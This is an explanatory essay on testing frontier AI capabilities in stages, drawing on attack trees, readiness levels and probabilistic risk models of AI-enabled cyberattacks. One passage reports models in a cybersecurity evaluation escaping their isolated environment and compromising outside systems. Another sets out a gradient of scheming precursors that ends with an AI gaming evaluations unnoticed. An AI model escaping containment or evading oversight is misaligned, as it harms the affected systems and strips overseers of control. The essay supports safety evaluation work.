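# Evaluating frontier AI capabilities in stages, and the risks that appear only when stages combine

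## What it means to test a capability in stages

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and outside testers run these evaluations on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Evaluators look mainly for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a network attack, helping someone make a biological weapon, or spreading to new computers without human control.

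Harms like these take many steps, and evaluators often cannot test the whole sequence, so they divide it into stages that they test and score separately. Each stage ends at a checkable point called a milestone. To test a late stage alone, an evaluator builds a prepared state, in which all the earlier stages are already complete, and starts the model there. In an end-to-end test, the model must carry out the whole task from the beginning. In both kinds of test, the model usually runs as an agent, in a loop with tools that let it act and see the results.

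### Capability evaluations and benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and over time. A capability evaluation may use the same tasks to draw a different kind of conclusion. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains the difference with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as money, materials, expertise or access. Actors start with different rungs in place, and a model may add some of the missing ones, so a benchmark score does not show how much the model helps a particular actor. For example, a model that explains a laboratory technique adds little for a professional who already knows it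 or a novice who has no laboratory, but it might add the last missing rung for someone in between.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start from the decision that the result will inform. They then write a threat model, which states who could cause which harm, by which steps, and with what help from an AI model. From the threat model, they pick the capabilities that would make a critical difference and set the level at which each becomes dangerous. The choice of actor changes which capabilities are worth testing. The paper's worked example concerns software developers who already work inside critical infrastructure, so it leaves out skill at researching the target from outside, because insiders already know the target.

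The decision is often about release. Many developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting the thresholds first, then having evaluators design tests to show when a model is getting close to one, so that the safeguards are ready in time. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that some company policies prescribe particular safeguards once a model has the capability, while others call for a further assessment of the overall risk before deployment. Named decision-makers typically have the authority to hold back a release or stop training.

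Gekker and colleagues point out that if an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release a model that puts people at risk. If the evaluation is too strict, the developer will restrict a useful model needlessly, and people may have stopped trusting the evaluations by the time a real danger appears.

Even a correct test result covers only part of the risk. Whether a model will use a capability depends on its propensities, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats as a separate thing to assess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that capability tests show that a capability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

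### Reasons to divide the task

One reason is that a small number of runs can't reliably distinguish an agent that rarely succeeds from one that never can. Suppose an agent completes a long task once in a thousand tries on average. An evaluator who runs it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, the same result as for an agent that can never do the task. With ten thousand tries, the evaluator would expect about ten successes from the first agent and none from the second.

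Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, say that capabilities a model displays only rarely are especially hard to assess. They examined the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues had proposed for such cases and which splits the task into subtasks, or stages. As Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage and runs it a few times. Agents usually succeed at a single stage more often than at the whole task, so a modest number of runs can yield a usable figure. But an agent can still fail every run at every stage, and the "clean sheet" of the title is that all-zero record.

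Stage results also distinguish cases that a pass-or-fail score treats as the same. A system that gets 90% of a procedure right and fails at the last step scores zero, as Gekker and colleagues note, the same as a system that never started. That score may be right for a model acting alone, but it is wrong if the concern is a model helping a person who can do the last step unaided.

Evaluators cannot run some tasks in full, whatever their budget. They cannot release a pathogen to find out whether a model was useful, and attacking a real company's network is a crime. The Frontier Model Forum reports such legal and safety obstacles for weapons and offensive cyber operations, and says that even realistic simulations often rely on proxies, which are safer tasks that resemble the harmful ones. It is easier to find a proxy for one stage than for the whole task.

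Dividing a task into stages does not by itself make the test safe. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Evaluators testing one stage still have to contain a model that may be able to carry out several.

Testing in stages can also give early warning. A model that fails the whole task may be failing at only one stage, and a developer would want to know that before training its successor. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to break hard challenges into component skills and give partial credit, so that they can see progress before the first complete success. A developer can also set a warning threshold on these results, low enough that a model crosses it before reaching the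 capability threshold.

It is uncertain how much warning staged testing gives. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that when a model is partly competent at several components of a dangerous capability, it is difficult to predict whether the model could acquire the missing ones during the task, from the material it is working with. Going from nearly all the components to the full capability may therefore not require a new model.

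### Fixed order, any order, alternative routes

Harmful outcomes do not always result from a single sequence of steps, although the word "stages" suggests one. Computer security has a convenient way to diagram the paths to such outcomes. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches.

Schneier's example is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so Schneier calls the point where they meet an OR node. To overhear the combination, the attacker has to listen in and also get the owner to say it. Both are necessary, so this is an AND node.

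An AND node doesn't specify the order of its subgoals. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defined another kind of node, which analysts had already been using in various informal versions, for a goal that the attacker can reach only by completing all the subgoals in a precise order. For example, a burglar may have to get into the building, then into the office, then into the safe. If the burglar also needs a van and a free evening, an AND node is enough for those, because they can be arranged in either order.

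The shape determines what an evaluator can conclude from a failure. If the outcome requires every part, in any order, it cannot happen when there is a part that the model truly cannot do and nobody else supplies. If there are alternative routes, failure on one leaves the others open. By Schneier's rule, an AND node is possible only if all its children are possible, while an OR node is possible if any of its children is possible.

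Order also affects how stages can be tested. An evaluator can test unordered prerequisites one by one from a clean start, but testing a late stage in a chain requires a prepared starting state. The evaluator has to guess what that state would be if the model had completed the earlier stages itself.

Real threat models mix these shapes, and the alternatives are the hardest part to list completely. Schneier says that his tree for the safe is incomplete. He also found that the places people worry about are usually not the weak ones. Users of the e-mail encryption program PGP worried about key length, when an attacker had much easier ways to read their messages than breaking the encryption. An evaluator who tests only the route experts have in mind can likewise miss an easier one.

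### Precursor capabilities

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose a reporting scheme designed to give early warning. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deception and related dangers in AI models. Their central term is "precursory capability", or "precursor", which means a simpler "but for" skill without which a more advanced action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which in turn requires proficiency with tools, precision, hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool. The idea draws partly on event trees, which engineers use in nuclear safety to diagram how an accident could unfold.

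A stage is a part of the task, and a precursor is a skill that one or more stages draw on.

In Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Pistillo and Stix place precursors on a gradient of zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their sample gradient is for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. In the earliest stage, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later, it can reason about human oversight of it, then about the need to undermine that oversight. In the last stage, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute when they first detect it, before deployment. They expect this to give clearer warnings and make developers' warning signs more consistent. In late 2024, those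 signs differed between developers. Anthropic's list of precursors to autonomy included survival in the real world and deceiving humans, OpenAI's included self-improvement, and Google DeepMind divided autonomy into acquiring resources and sustaining additional copies of the model.

The "but for" definition is strict, as comparing the vault thief with Schneier's safe shows. A thief who bribes the owner for the combination needs no locksmithing, so locksmithing is a precursor to picking the lock but not to the theft itself. Few skills are necessary on every route, and those that are tend to be so general that finding them in a model is hardly a warning. A missing precursor is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't cause the harm, because it rules out only the routes that require it. Having every precursor doesn't prove that the model can cause the harm either, because precursors are only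 necessary conditions and the model must still combine them.

### From the parts to the whole

Consider an invented task with four stages, A to D, which a model must complete in that order. An evaluator builds a starting point for each stage, runs the model many times from each, and gets these results:

| Stage | Starting point | Tries that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A | The beginning of the task | 90% |
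| B | A complete | 80% |
| C | A and B complete | 50% |
| D | A, B and C complete | 10% |

Stage D is the bottleneck, the stage that most limits success on the whole task. But whoever decides whether to release the model wants to know the chance that it completes the whole task, which the evaluator has not measured. When do results on individual stages justify a claim about the whole task?

People make such claims in both directions. A developer may cite the low score on D to argue that the model is safe because it cannot do something the harm requires, which is called an inability argument. A critic may cite A, B and C to argue that the model can already do most of what the harm requires.

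Evidence from biology gives a reason to doubt the critic's inference. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. That is a large uplift, the term for how much better people do with a model than without it. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. Participants in the two studies did different tasks, so the comparison is loose, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. Still, the protocol result alone would have been a poor predictor of the laboratory result.

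The developer's inference also has gaps. The evaluator may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. In that case, 10% understates what the model can do at D. There may also be a way around D, or a person willing to do D for the model. A 10% success rate is a weak barrier if the model can simply try D again, but a much stronger one if a failure sends it back to A. Some risks are also compositional, meaning that they appear only when parts are combined.

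The evaluator's prepared version of "A, B and C complete" may also be tidier than anything the model would leave behind, or it may lack something the model would have learned along the way and could use at D. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the model succeeds at least as often from a prepared state as from any state it would actually reach in use, and they call this the "transport assumption". Their calculations about deployment depend on it, but the stage tests do not check it.

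## Staged assessment in engineering and its use on AI

Engineers judged large systems by testing their parts long before anyone evaluated an AI model in stages. Two of their methods now have AI versions. Readiness levels rate a technology's maturity by the tests it has passed. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of a serious accident from the chances of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Users of both methods learned that good results on separate parts can make the whole look better than it is, and added corrections for this.

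### Readiness levels for single technologies

NASA began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s to assess technologies for use in space, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* dates the scale's introduction to the 1980s, when it had seven levels. It later grew to nine. For each level, NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists exit criteria, which are the evidence that engineers must document to complete it:

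| Level | What engineers have | Evidence that completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative | A written account of its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | A proof of concept for the critical function | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | A rough working version in a laboratory | Test performance that agrees with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
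| 5 | A better version in simulated operating conditions | Test performance that agrees with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype under critical environmental conditions | Test performance that agrees with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype in the actual operating environment | Test performance that agrees with predictions |
| 8 | The final product, tested for that environment | Test performance that verifies predictions |
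| 9 | The final product on a real mission | Documented mission results |

From level 3 to level 8, engineers have to compare their results with predictions, so a working demonstration alone is not enough. AI evaluators rarely have a comparable prediction to check and usually run a model to find out what it can do.

Buyers use the scale to decide when to build a new technology into a larger project. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audited US government spending, reported that programs that began with a technology at level 5 or below had significant delays and cost increases. It recommended waiting until a technology reached the equivalent of level 7 before putting it into a weapon system, according to a presentation from Stevens Institute of Technology (2006).

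### Scoring the joins between components

A later presentation from Stevens Institute of Technology (2007) pointed out that readiness levels measure individual technologies and leave out integration. Two components can each reach level 9 without ever having worked together. The presentation proposed an integration readiness level for each connection between two technologies, and Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009) worked out criteria for judging it. A formula combines both kinds of level into a system readiness level.

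To use the formula, engineers first divide every level by 9, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. For each component, they multiply the readiness of each component it connects to by the level of that connection, add these products to the component's own readiness, and divide by the number of terms in the sum. The system's score is the average of these results over all components.

Take an invented drone with a camera at level 9, a navigation computer at level 6 and motors at level 6. The connection between computer and motors is at level 7. The connection between camera and computer is only at level 1, which means little more than that engineers have identified the interface. The camera and motors do not connect directly. The scores are:

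- Camera: (1 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.54
- Computer: (1 × 0.67 + 0.11 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 3 = 0.43
- Motors: (1 × 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.59

The system's average score is 0.52. The computer and the motors are both at level 6, but the computer scores lower because its connection to the camera is poor. If engineers brought that connection up to level 7, the system would score 0.67 without any improvement in the components.

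The formula can also rank systems oddly. Another drone with all three components at level 6 and both connections at level 5 would score 0.50, slightly less than the first drone, whose camera is practically disconnected. Averaging lets the first drone's mature camera make up for the missing connection in the score, although it could not do so in flight.

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objected that several major defense programs had adopted the score before anyone had adequately examined its realism and mathematical validity. Readiness levels are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. It is therefore unclear what a product or average of them means, even though the matrix arithmetic makes the score look like a measurement.

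The exercise may still be worth doing for the questions it raises. An engineer who asks about the camera's connection will find the problem whatever the final number is. Sauser, a developer of the method, reports that programs tend to play down integration and so overestimate their maturity. He also found that rating the connections led to useful team discussions.

### Readiness scales for AI

Engineers can follow most space hardware through the levels by tracking physical quantities such as size, weight and power. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for autonomous systems, whose capabilities consist of decisions and their outcomes. These systems must behave properly in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances. They also take over authority from human operators, whose judgment was assumed in the original scale. Hobbs and colleagues therefore propose rating trust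 separately from readiness.

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a narrow AI system for military use can reach readiness level 7, with a prototype working in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a target-recognition system might do well in clear weather and badly in fog. A single field demonstration can easily miss such a weakness because it tests the system only in that day's conditions.

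Their alternative sets minimum standards that a system must meet before deployment on five criteria: alignment with the commanders' goals and rules, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness, and the readiness of the people who will use the system. Justified confidence requires tests across many conditions, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail. These tests improve the evidence, but they can't remove the original problem because testers still choose the conditions.

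In case studies reported in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), some commercially mature systems, at level 9 on NASA's scale, were rated as low as level 1 under this five-part framework. A low rating does not necessarily mean that the system performs badly in new settings, because poor governance or untrained users can also keep the rating low.

Other groups have adapted the scale in ways that Vasquez and colleagues try to combine. The European Commission's AI Watch initiative plotted readiness against generality and found that only narrow applications reach the highest readiness levels. A speech recognizer may have worked for years on one bank's telephone menu, while recognizing any speaker in any setting is still a research problem. Vasquez and colleagues therefore rate a technology at the level of generality its makers claim. If the makers claim to handle all speech but their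 evidence comes from the telephone menu, the rating depends on how far that evidence supports the broad claim, and it is usually lower than the rating for the menu alone.

They also take a minimum instead of an average. An assessor first finds the level that matches the most realistic environment in which the system has worked. Known defects then cap that level. For example, a system in a field trial can't keep a high rating if it is unclear whether its makers may legally use the data. A system made of several essential parts gets the rating of its least mature part. If connections count as parts, the drone with the disconnected camera is at level 1.

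This rule is cautious for a buyer, because the expensive mistake is to deploy something unready. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry instead about rating a model too low, since a person may do the weakest stage for it. Vasquez and colleagues also do not lower the rating when a description omits a topic. A safety evaluator could not use that default either, because an untested stage would then count as no problem.

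### Fault trees, event trees and shared causes

Unlike a readiness scale, PRA produces a probability or an expected loss. Analysts start with ways something could go wrong and use two kinds of diagram to work out how likely each is. An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe in a reactor, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back to its causes, using the same AND and OR nodes as Schneier's attack trees.

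According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both diagrams to analyze catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts broke an accident into events whose probabilities they could estimate, then combined those probabilities to estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to observe directly.

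The combined estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst treats related failures as independent. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake repeated during maintenance. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared cause has probability 0.001. Each pump also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009, and the chance that both do so is 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total probability of losing both pumps is about 0.0011, eleven times the first estimate, although each pump is as reliable as before.

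If the pipe breaks once in a thousand years on average, the estimated time between accidents falls from ten million years to about 900,000. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too and the probability of joint failure would stay near 0.001. Testing the pumps one at a time would not reveal this. With an AI agent, the concern is shared causes of success, since one underlying skill may help with several stages.

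### A risk assessment framework for AI in general

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for general-purpose AI systems. The method is meant to help assessors search for risks systematically and write down their assumptions, instead of testing only a few well-known dangers.

An assessor works through a taxonomy with four main headings: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the tools and access it has), and the parts of the world it could affect. For each entry, the assessor asks how it could interact with the others and whether it could be a bottleneck. The assessor considers hazards from incompetence, such as wrong advice about a medicine, and from competence, such as expert advice about a poison.

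The assessor then traces pathways forward from these entries to harm, and backward from harm to the entries. For example, the assessor might ask what a system with access to a company's files could do with them, or what the system would need to cause a leak of private data. This analysis may suggest a route that testers have not tried, and the testers' results then help the assessor judge whether that route is realistic.

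The assessor next estimates likelihood and severity. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because too few relevant failures have occurred to calculate a precise probability. Reference scales help different assessors use the bands consistently. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook collects the results in a report card. Decision-makers weigh the report card along with other evidence and their own criteria for acceptable risk.

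The bands make it harder to read false precision into a guess, but they are still judgments. The written assumptions may matter more, because they let someone who disagrees with an estimate see where it came from.

### Risk models built on attack tactics

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made the calculation more specific in a report from December 2025. They built nine models of cyberattacks and estimated how much AI would increase the damage from each. Every model has the same basic formula:

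expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success

The nine scenarios run from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues chose them by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then favoring historically common combinations and removing unrealistic ones and near-duplicates. They also left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. Their results therefore cannot show how often AI helps in cyberattacks generally.

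Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' behavior. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as Initial Access and Lateral Movement, and techniques for achieving each one. They chose not to draw a detailed attack tree for a typical network, because networks differ, data about any particular setup is sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities.

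A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. When techniques need to be modeled separately, the model specifies whether the attacker needs all of them, can try each until one works, or has to choose one. For example, if two independent techniques succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, an attacker who needs both has a 0.12 chance of success. An attacker who needs only one and can try both has a 0.58 chance, and one who must choose has a 0.3 or 0.4 chance, depending on the choice.

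The modelers first estimated a baseline for each quantity, assuming that AI gives attackers negligible help. They used records mostly from the previous two or three years, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

**Linking benchmark scores to steps.** Murray and colleagues considered some two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles and measures the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. The modelers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each step, they then asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

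Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), although phishing depends on it. In such cases, Murray and colleagues assume that ability on the benchmark gives some indication of ability elsewhere.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. For one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium companies, each expert had to give 50 such sets of numbers.

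This took so much work that the nine experts covered only that model. For the other eight, the modelers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. To save effort, the modelers also skipped any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%. AI could raise the probability of one such factor by at most 18%, but it could raise the combined probability of three by about 60%, so skipping several can leave out a substantial effect.

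The chance that an attack attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each tactic, given success at the earlier ones. Small improvements to each tactic therefore compound. In a hypothetical attack with three tactics, chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give an overall chance of 0.12. If AI raises each by 0.1, the overall chance rises to 0.21, an increase of 75%. If there are also 20% more attackers and each makes 10% more attempts, the expected loss more than doubles, even if the damage per successful attack stays the same.

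**Simulating the uncertainty.** The modelers turned each set of estimates into a probability distribution, because multiplying best guesses would ignore how unsure the experts were. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses. Each draw uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about several steps, those estimates are used together.

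### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues ran the models at two levels of AI capability. The first matched the best benchmark results as of about October 2025, which were 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and the second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task they used. Expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, and were much higher again for the hypothetical AI. No single factor explained the increases, and more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs. Overall, AI helped most with the tactics of Execution, Impact and Initial Access, though the gains varied widely between scenarios.

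Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase at the 2025 level. The simulated experts' stated reason was that language models can write personalized messages and gather information about targets. Neither benchmark measures these abilities, so the result depends mostly on the simulating model's prior assumptions about AI and very little on the benchmark scores.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues think that part of the drop came from how the estimates entered the calculation. For quantities such as damage, they use a distribution whose mean is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but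 could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1.5 million. The mean is $400,000. If a simulated expert keeps $200,000 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $150,000 and $250,000, the mean falls by half, to $200,000, even though nobody has argued that attacks became less harmful.

Human experts and the language model both gave estimates for the ransomware model for small and medium companies. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the experts' numbers as with the language model's. The experts may also be wrong. One gave an estimate for the AI case that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. But if the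 language model was as conservative in the other eight scenarios, those risk models give lower estimates than human experts would have.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They defend publishing the numbers because experts can pinpoint where they disagree more easily with a specific number than with a phrase like "significant risk".

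### Which assumptions carry over to AI

Classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works best when a system has known failure modes, a fixed design, separable parts, and records of past failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 report drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, examines how far AI risk models can work without these conditions.

The assumption that analysts know the failure modes is the hardest to justify for AI. A reactor has a limited set of components and operating conditions, while people can use a general-purpose AI system for almost anything. The taxonomy from Wisakanto and colleagues should help assessors look in more places, but it can't guarantee that they find every danger, and its designers recommend a generous margin for unforeseen risks. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need another method. Even a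 foreseeable attack is difficult to model if nobody carries it out today, because the increase in risk is a multiple of the baseline number of attackers, which is zero.

Workshop participants suggested treating many current risk models as lower bounds on total risk, because the models cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help defenders decide which protections to build first, but a developer can't use it to show that a system is safe. The estimate might not even be a lower bound, since a model could overestimate the risk from the scenarios it includes by more than the risk from those it leaves out.

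AI systems also lack a fixed design. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing them to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. The cyber models partly avoid this problem because their inputs are capability levels rather than particular AI models. When a developer releases a new AI model, an analyst can enter its benchmark results and reuse the experts' estimates. This works less well if the new model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones, because the estimates assume that a model that solves a task can also solve the easier ones.

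Attackers and defenders also keep changing. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defense because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster. That may be reasonable for the near future, but it becomes less convincing as defenders catch up. The workshop report discusses adding time and feedback between the two sides, though this would require many more estimates and make the results more uncertain. Standard Bayesian networks, the diagrams of conditional probabilities behind the cyber models, also can't represent feedback loops directly. Modelers could instead keep each model simple and replace it often, but workshop participants doubted the field had the resources to keep up.

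Whether parts can be assessed separately depends on what the analyst divides. An engineer can assess a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can yet do the same with the internal parts of a neural network. Murray and colleagues instead divide the attack, which does have distinguishable steps, though those steps may share causes. The workshop report notes that an AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for avoiding detection, yet most current risk models treat such quantities as independent. Estimating the relationship between each pair of quantities soon becomes impractical, because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

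The modelers reply that their estimates depend on the benchmark score. A more capable AI model raises the chances of success at several steps together, and the calculation includes this because it uses the same score for all of them. But it leaves out other shared causes. For instance, a company with careless security may be easier to attack at every step, whichever AI model the attacker uses.

Experts estimated each tactic's chance of success given success at the previous one on the list. The product of these estimates is exact if success at one tactic means the attacker succeeded at all the earlier ones, as in a strict sequence. The list need not follow the order of the attack, so the product may be only an approximation. The method also treats each tactic as either succeeding or failing, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get through a step and leave traces that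 make a later one harder. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they use prepared states.

Failure data is scarce even for ordinary cybercrime. Attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. There are no records of catastrophes caused with AI, so analysts can't compare predictions with outcomes as they can for floods. The baseline of what attackers do without AI is also becoming harder to measure, because criminals are adopting AI without announcing it, which leaves fewer attacks that can serve as examples.

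Expert judgment fills the gap, and workshop participants were divided over using language models in place of experts. The report warns of circularity, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as the systems being assessed. It proposes building several risk models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions they share. If two risk models give different estimates of the losses but show the same protection reducing them most, a defender may be able to act on that shared result. The result is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts and benchmarks, since they could share the same mistakes.

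The report also recommends checking individual parts of a model with randomized trials, such as comparing how novice hackers perform with and without AI. Murray and colleagues agree that direct measurements would be better where possible. But such trials are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers, and no trial can measure an AI model that does not exist yet. Murray and colleagues rely on experts because experts can make estimates for future models, though nobody can check those estimates until the models exist.

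## Dividing a harmful capability into stages

Murray and colleagues took the steps of a cyberattack from a public catalog and asked experts about each one. Evaluators who test an AI model directly also have to turn each step into a task the model can attempt, and for many harms they have to write the list of steps themselves.

Evaluators start from the threat model. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 who want to make a biological weapon. It assumes that specialized laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups. Expert advice on technique could help them past it, so the evaluator tests the model with troubleshooting questions about experiments. Because the assumption is stated, readers who doubt it can see that a high troubleshooting score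 is less alarming if novices mostly fail because they can't get the materials.

A test like this covers only one barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends matching each task to a step on a pathway to harm, so that the scores together help estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. The estimate can only be as good as the list of steps, and evaluators have compiled their lists in quite different ways.

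### Cyberattacks: finding the costly phases

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cyberattack Chain, an existing model from the defense company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven phases. Rodriguez and colleagues test by phase because some phases take so much time and skill that only well-funded groups can attempt advanced attacks. For example, an expert may need months to find a software flaw that nobody else knows about. They think the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make such phases much faster and easier, so they looked for the phases that demand the most time and skill from attackers.

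The researchers chose the attacks by analyzing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. Some of these attempts came from records of how known hacking groups had used Gemini, Google's AI model. The researchers also used reports of past breaches from Google's security teams and a public database of major incidents.

They then selected seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

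- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- zero-day attacks, which use unknown flaws
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

**Finding the bottlenecks.** Rodriguez and colleagues used detailed reconstructions of real attacks to make a first list of the difficult steps in each type of attack. To check the list, they chose 13 especially damaging attacks from 2010 onward and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of work and direct expenses, such as hardware, needed to repeat each phase. The experts gave ranges and assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. Two experts made estimates for seven of the attacks. For the other six, one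 expert made the estimates and another commented on them.

Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
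| Weaponization | Prepares the means of attack | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to make it work | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |
| Command and Control | Directs the compromised machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on Objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% |

More than half of the cost comes from the preparatory phases, Reconnaissance and Weaponization. The averages cover only 13 attacks, so they are sensitive to individual cases. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the share for Actions on Objectives from 18% to 11%.

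The choice of a Google specialist also affects the result. A phase that takes a specialist two days may be impossible for an amateur, even if it accounts for a small share of the cost. The estimates are therefore better for finding where skilled attackers could save money than for finding what stops unskilled ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the bottleneck skills with 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular. The company had kept the challenges private, so a model was unlikely to have seen them in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and it could issue up to 30 commands. Some challenges involved a flaw in a single machine, some required the model to avoid detection, and others required it to combine several skills in a simulated network.

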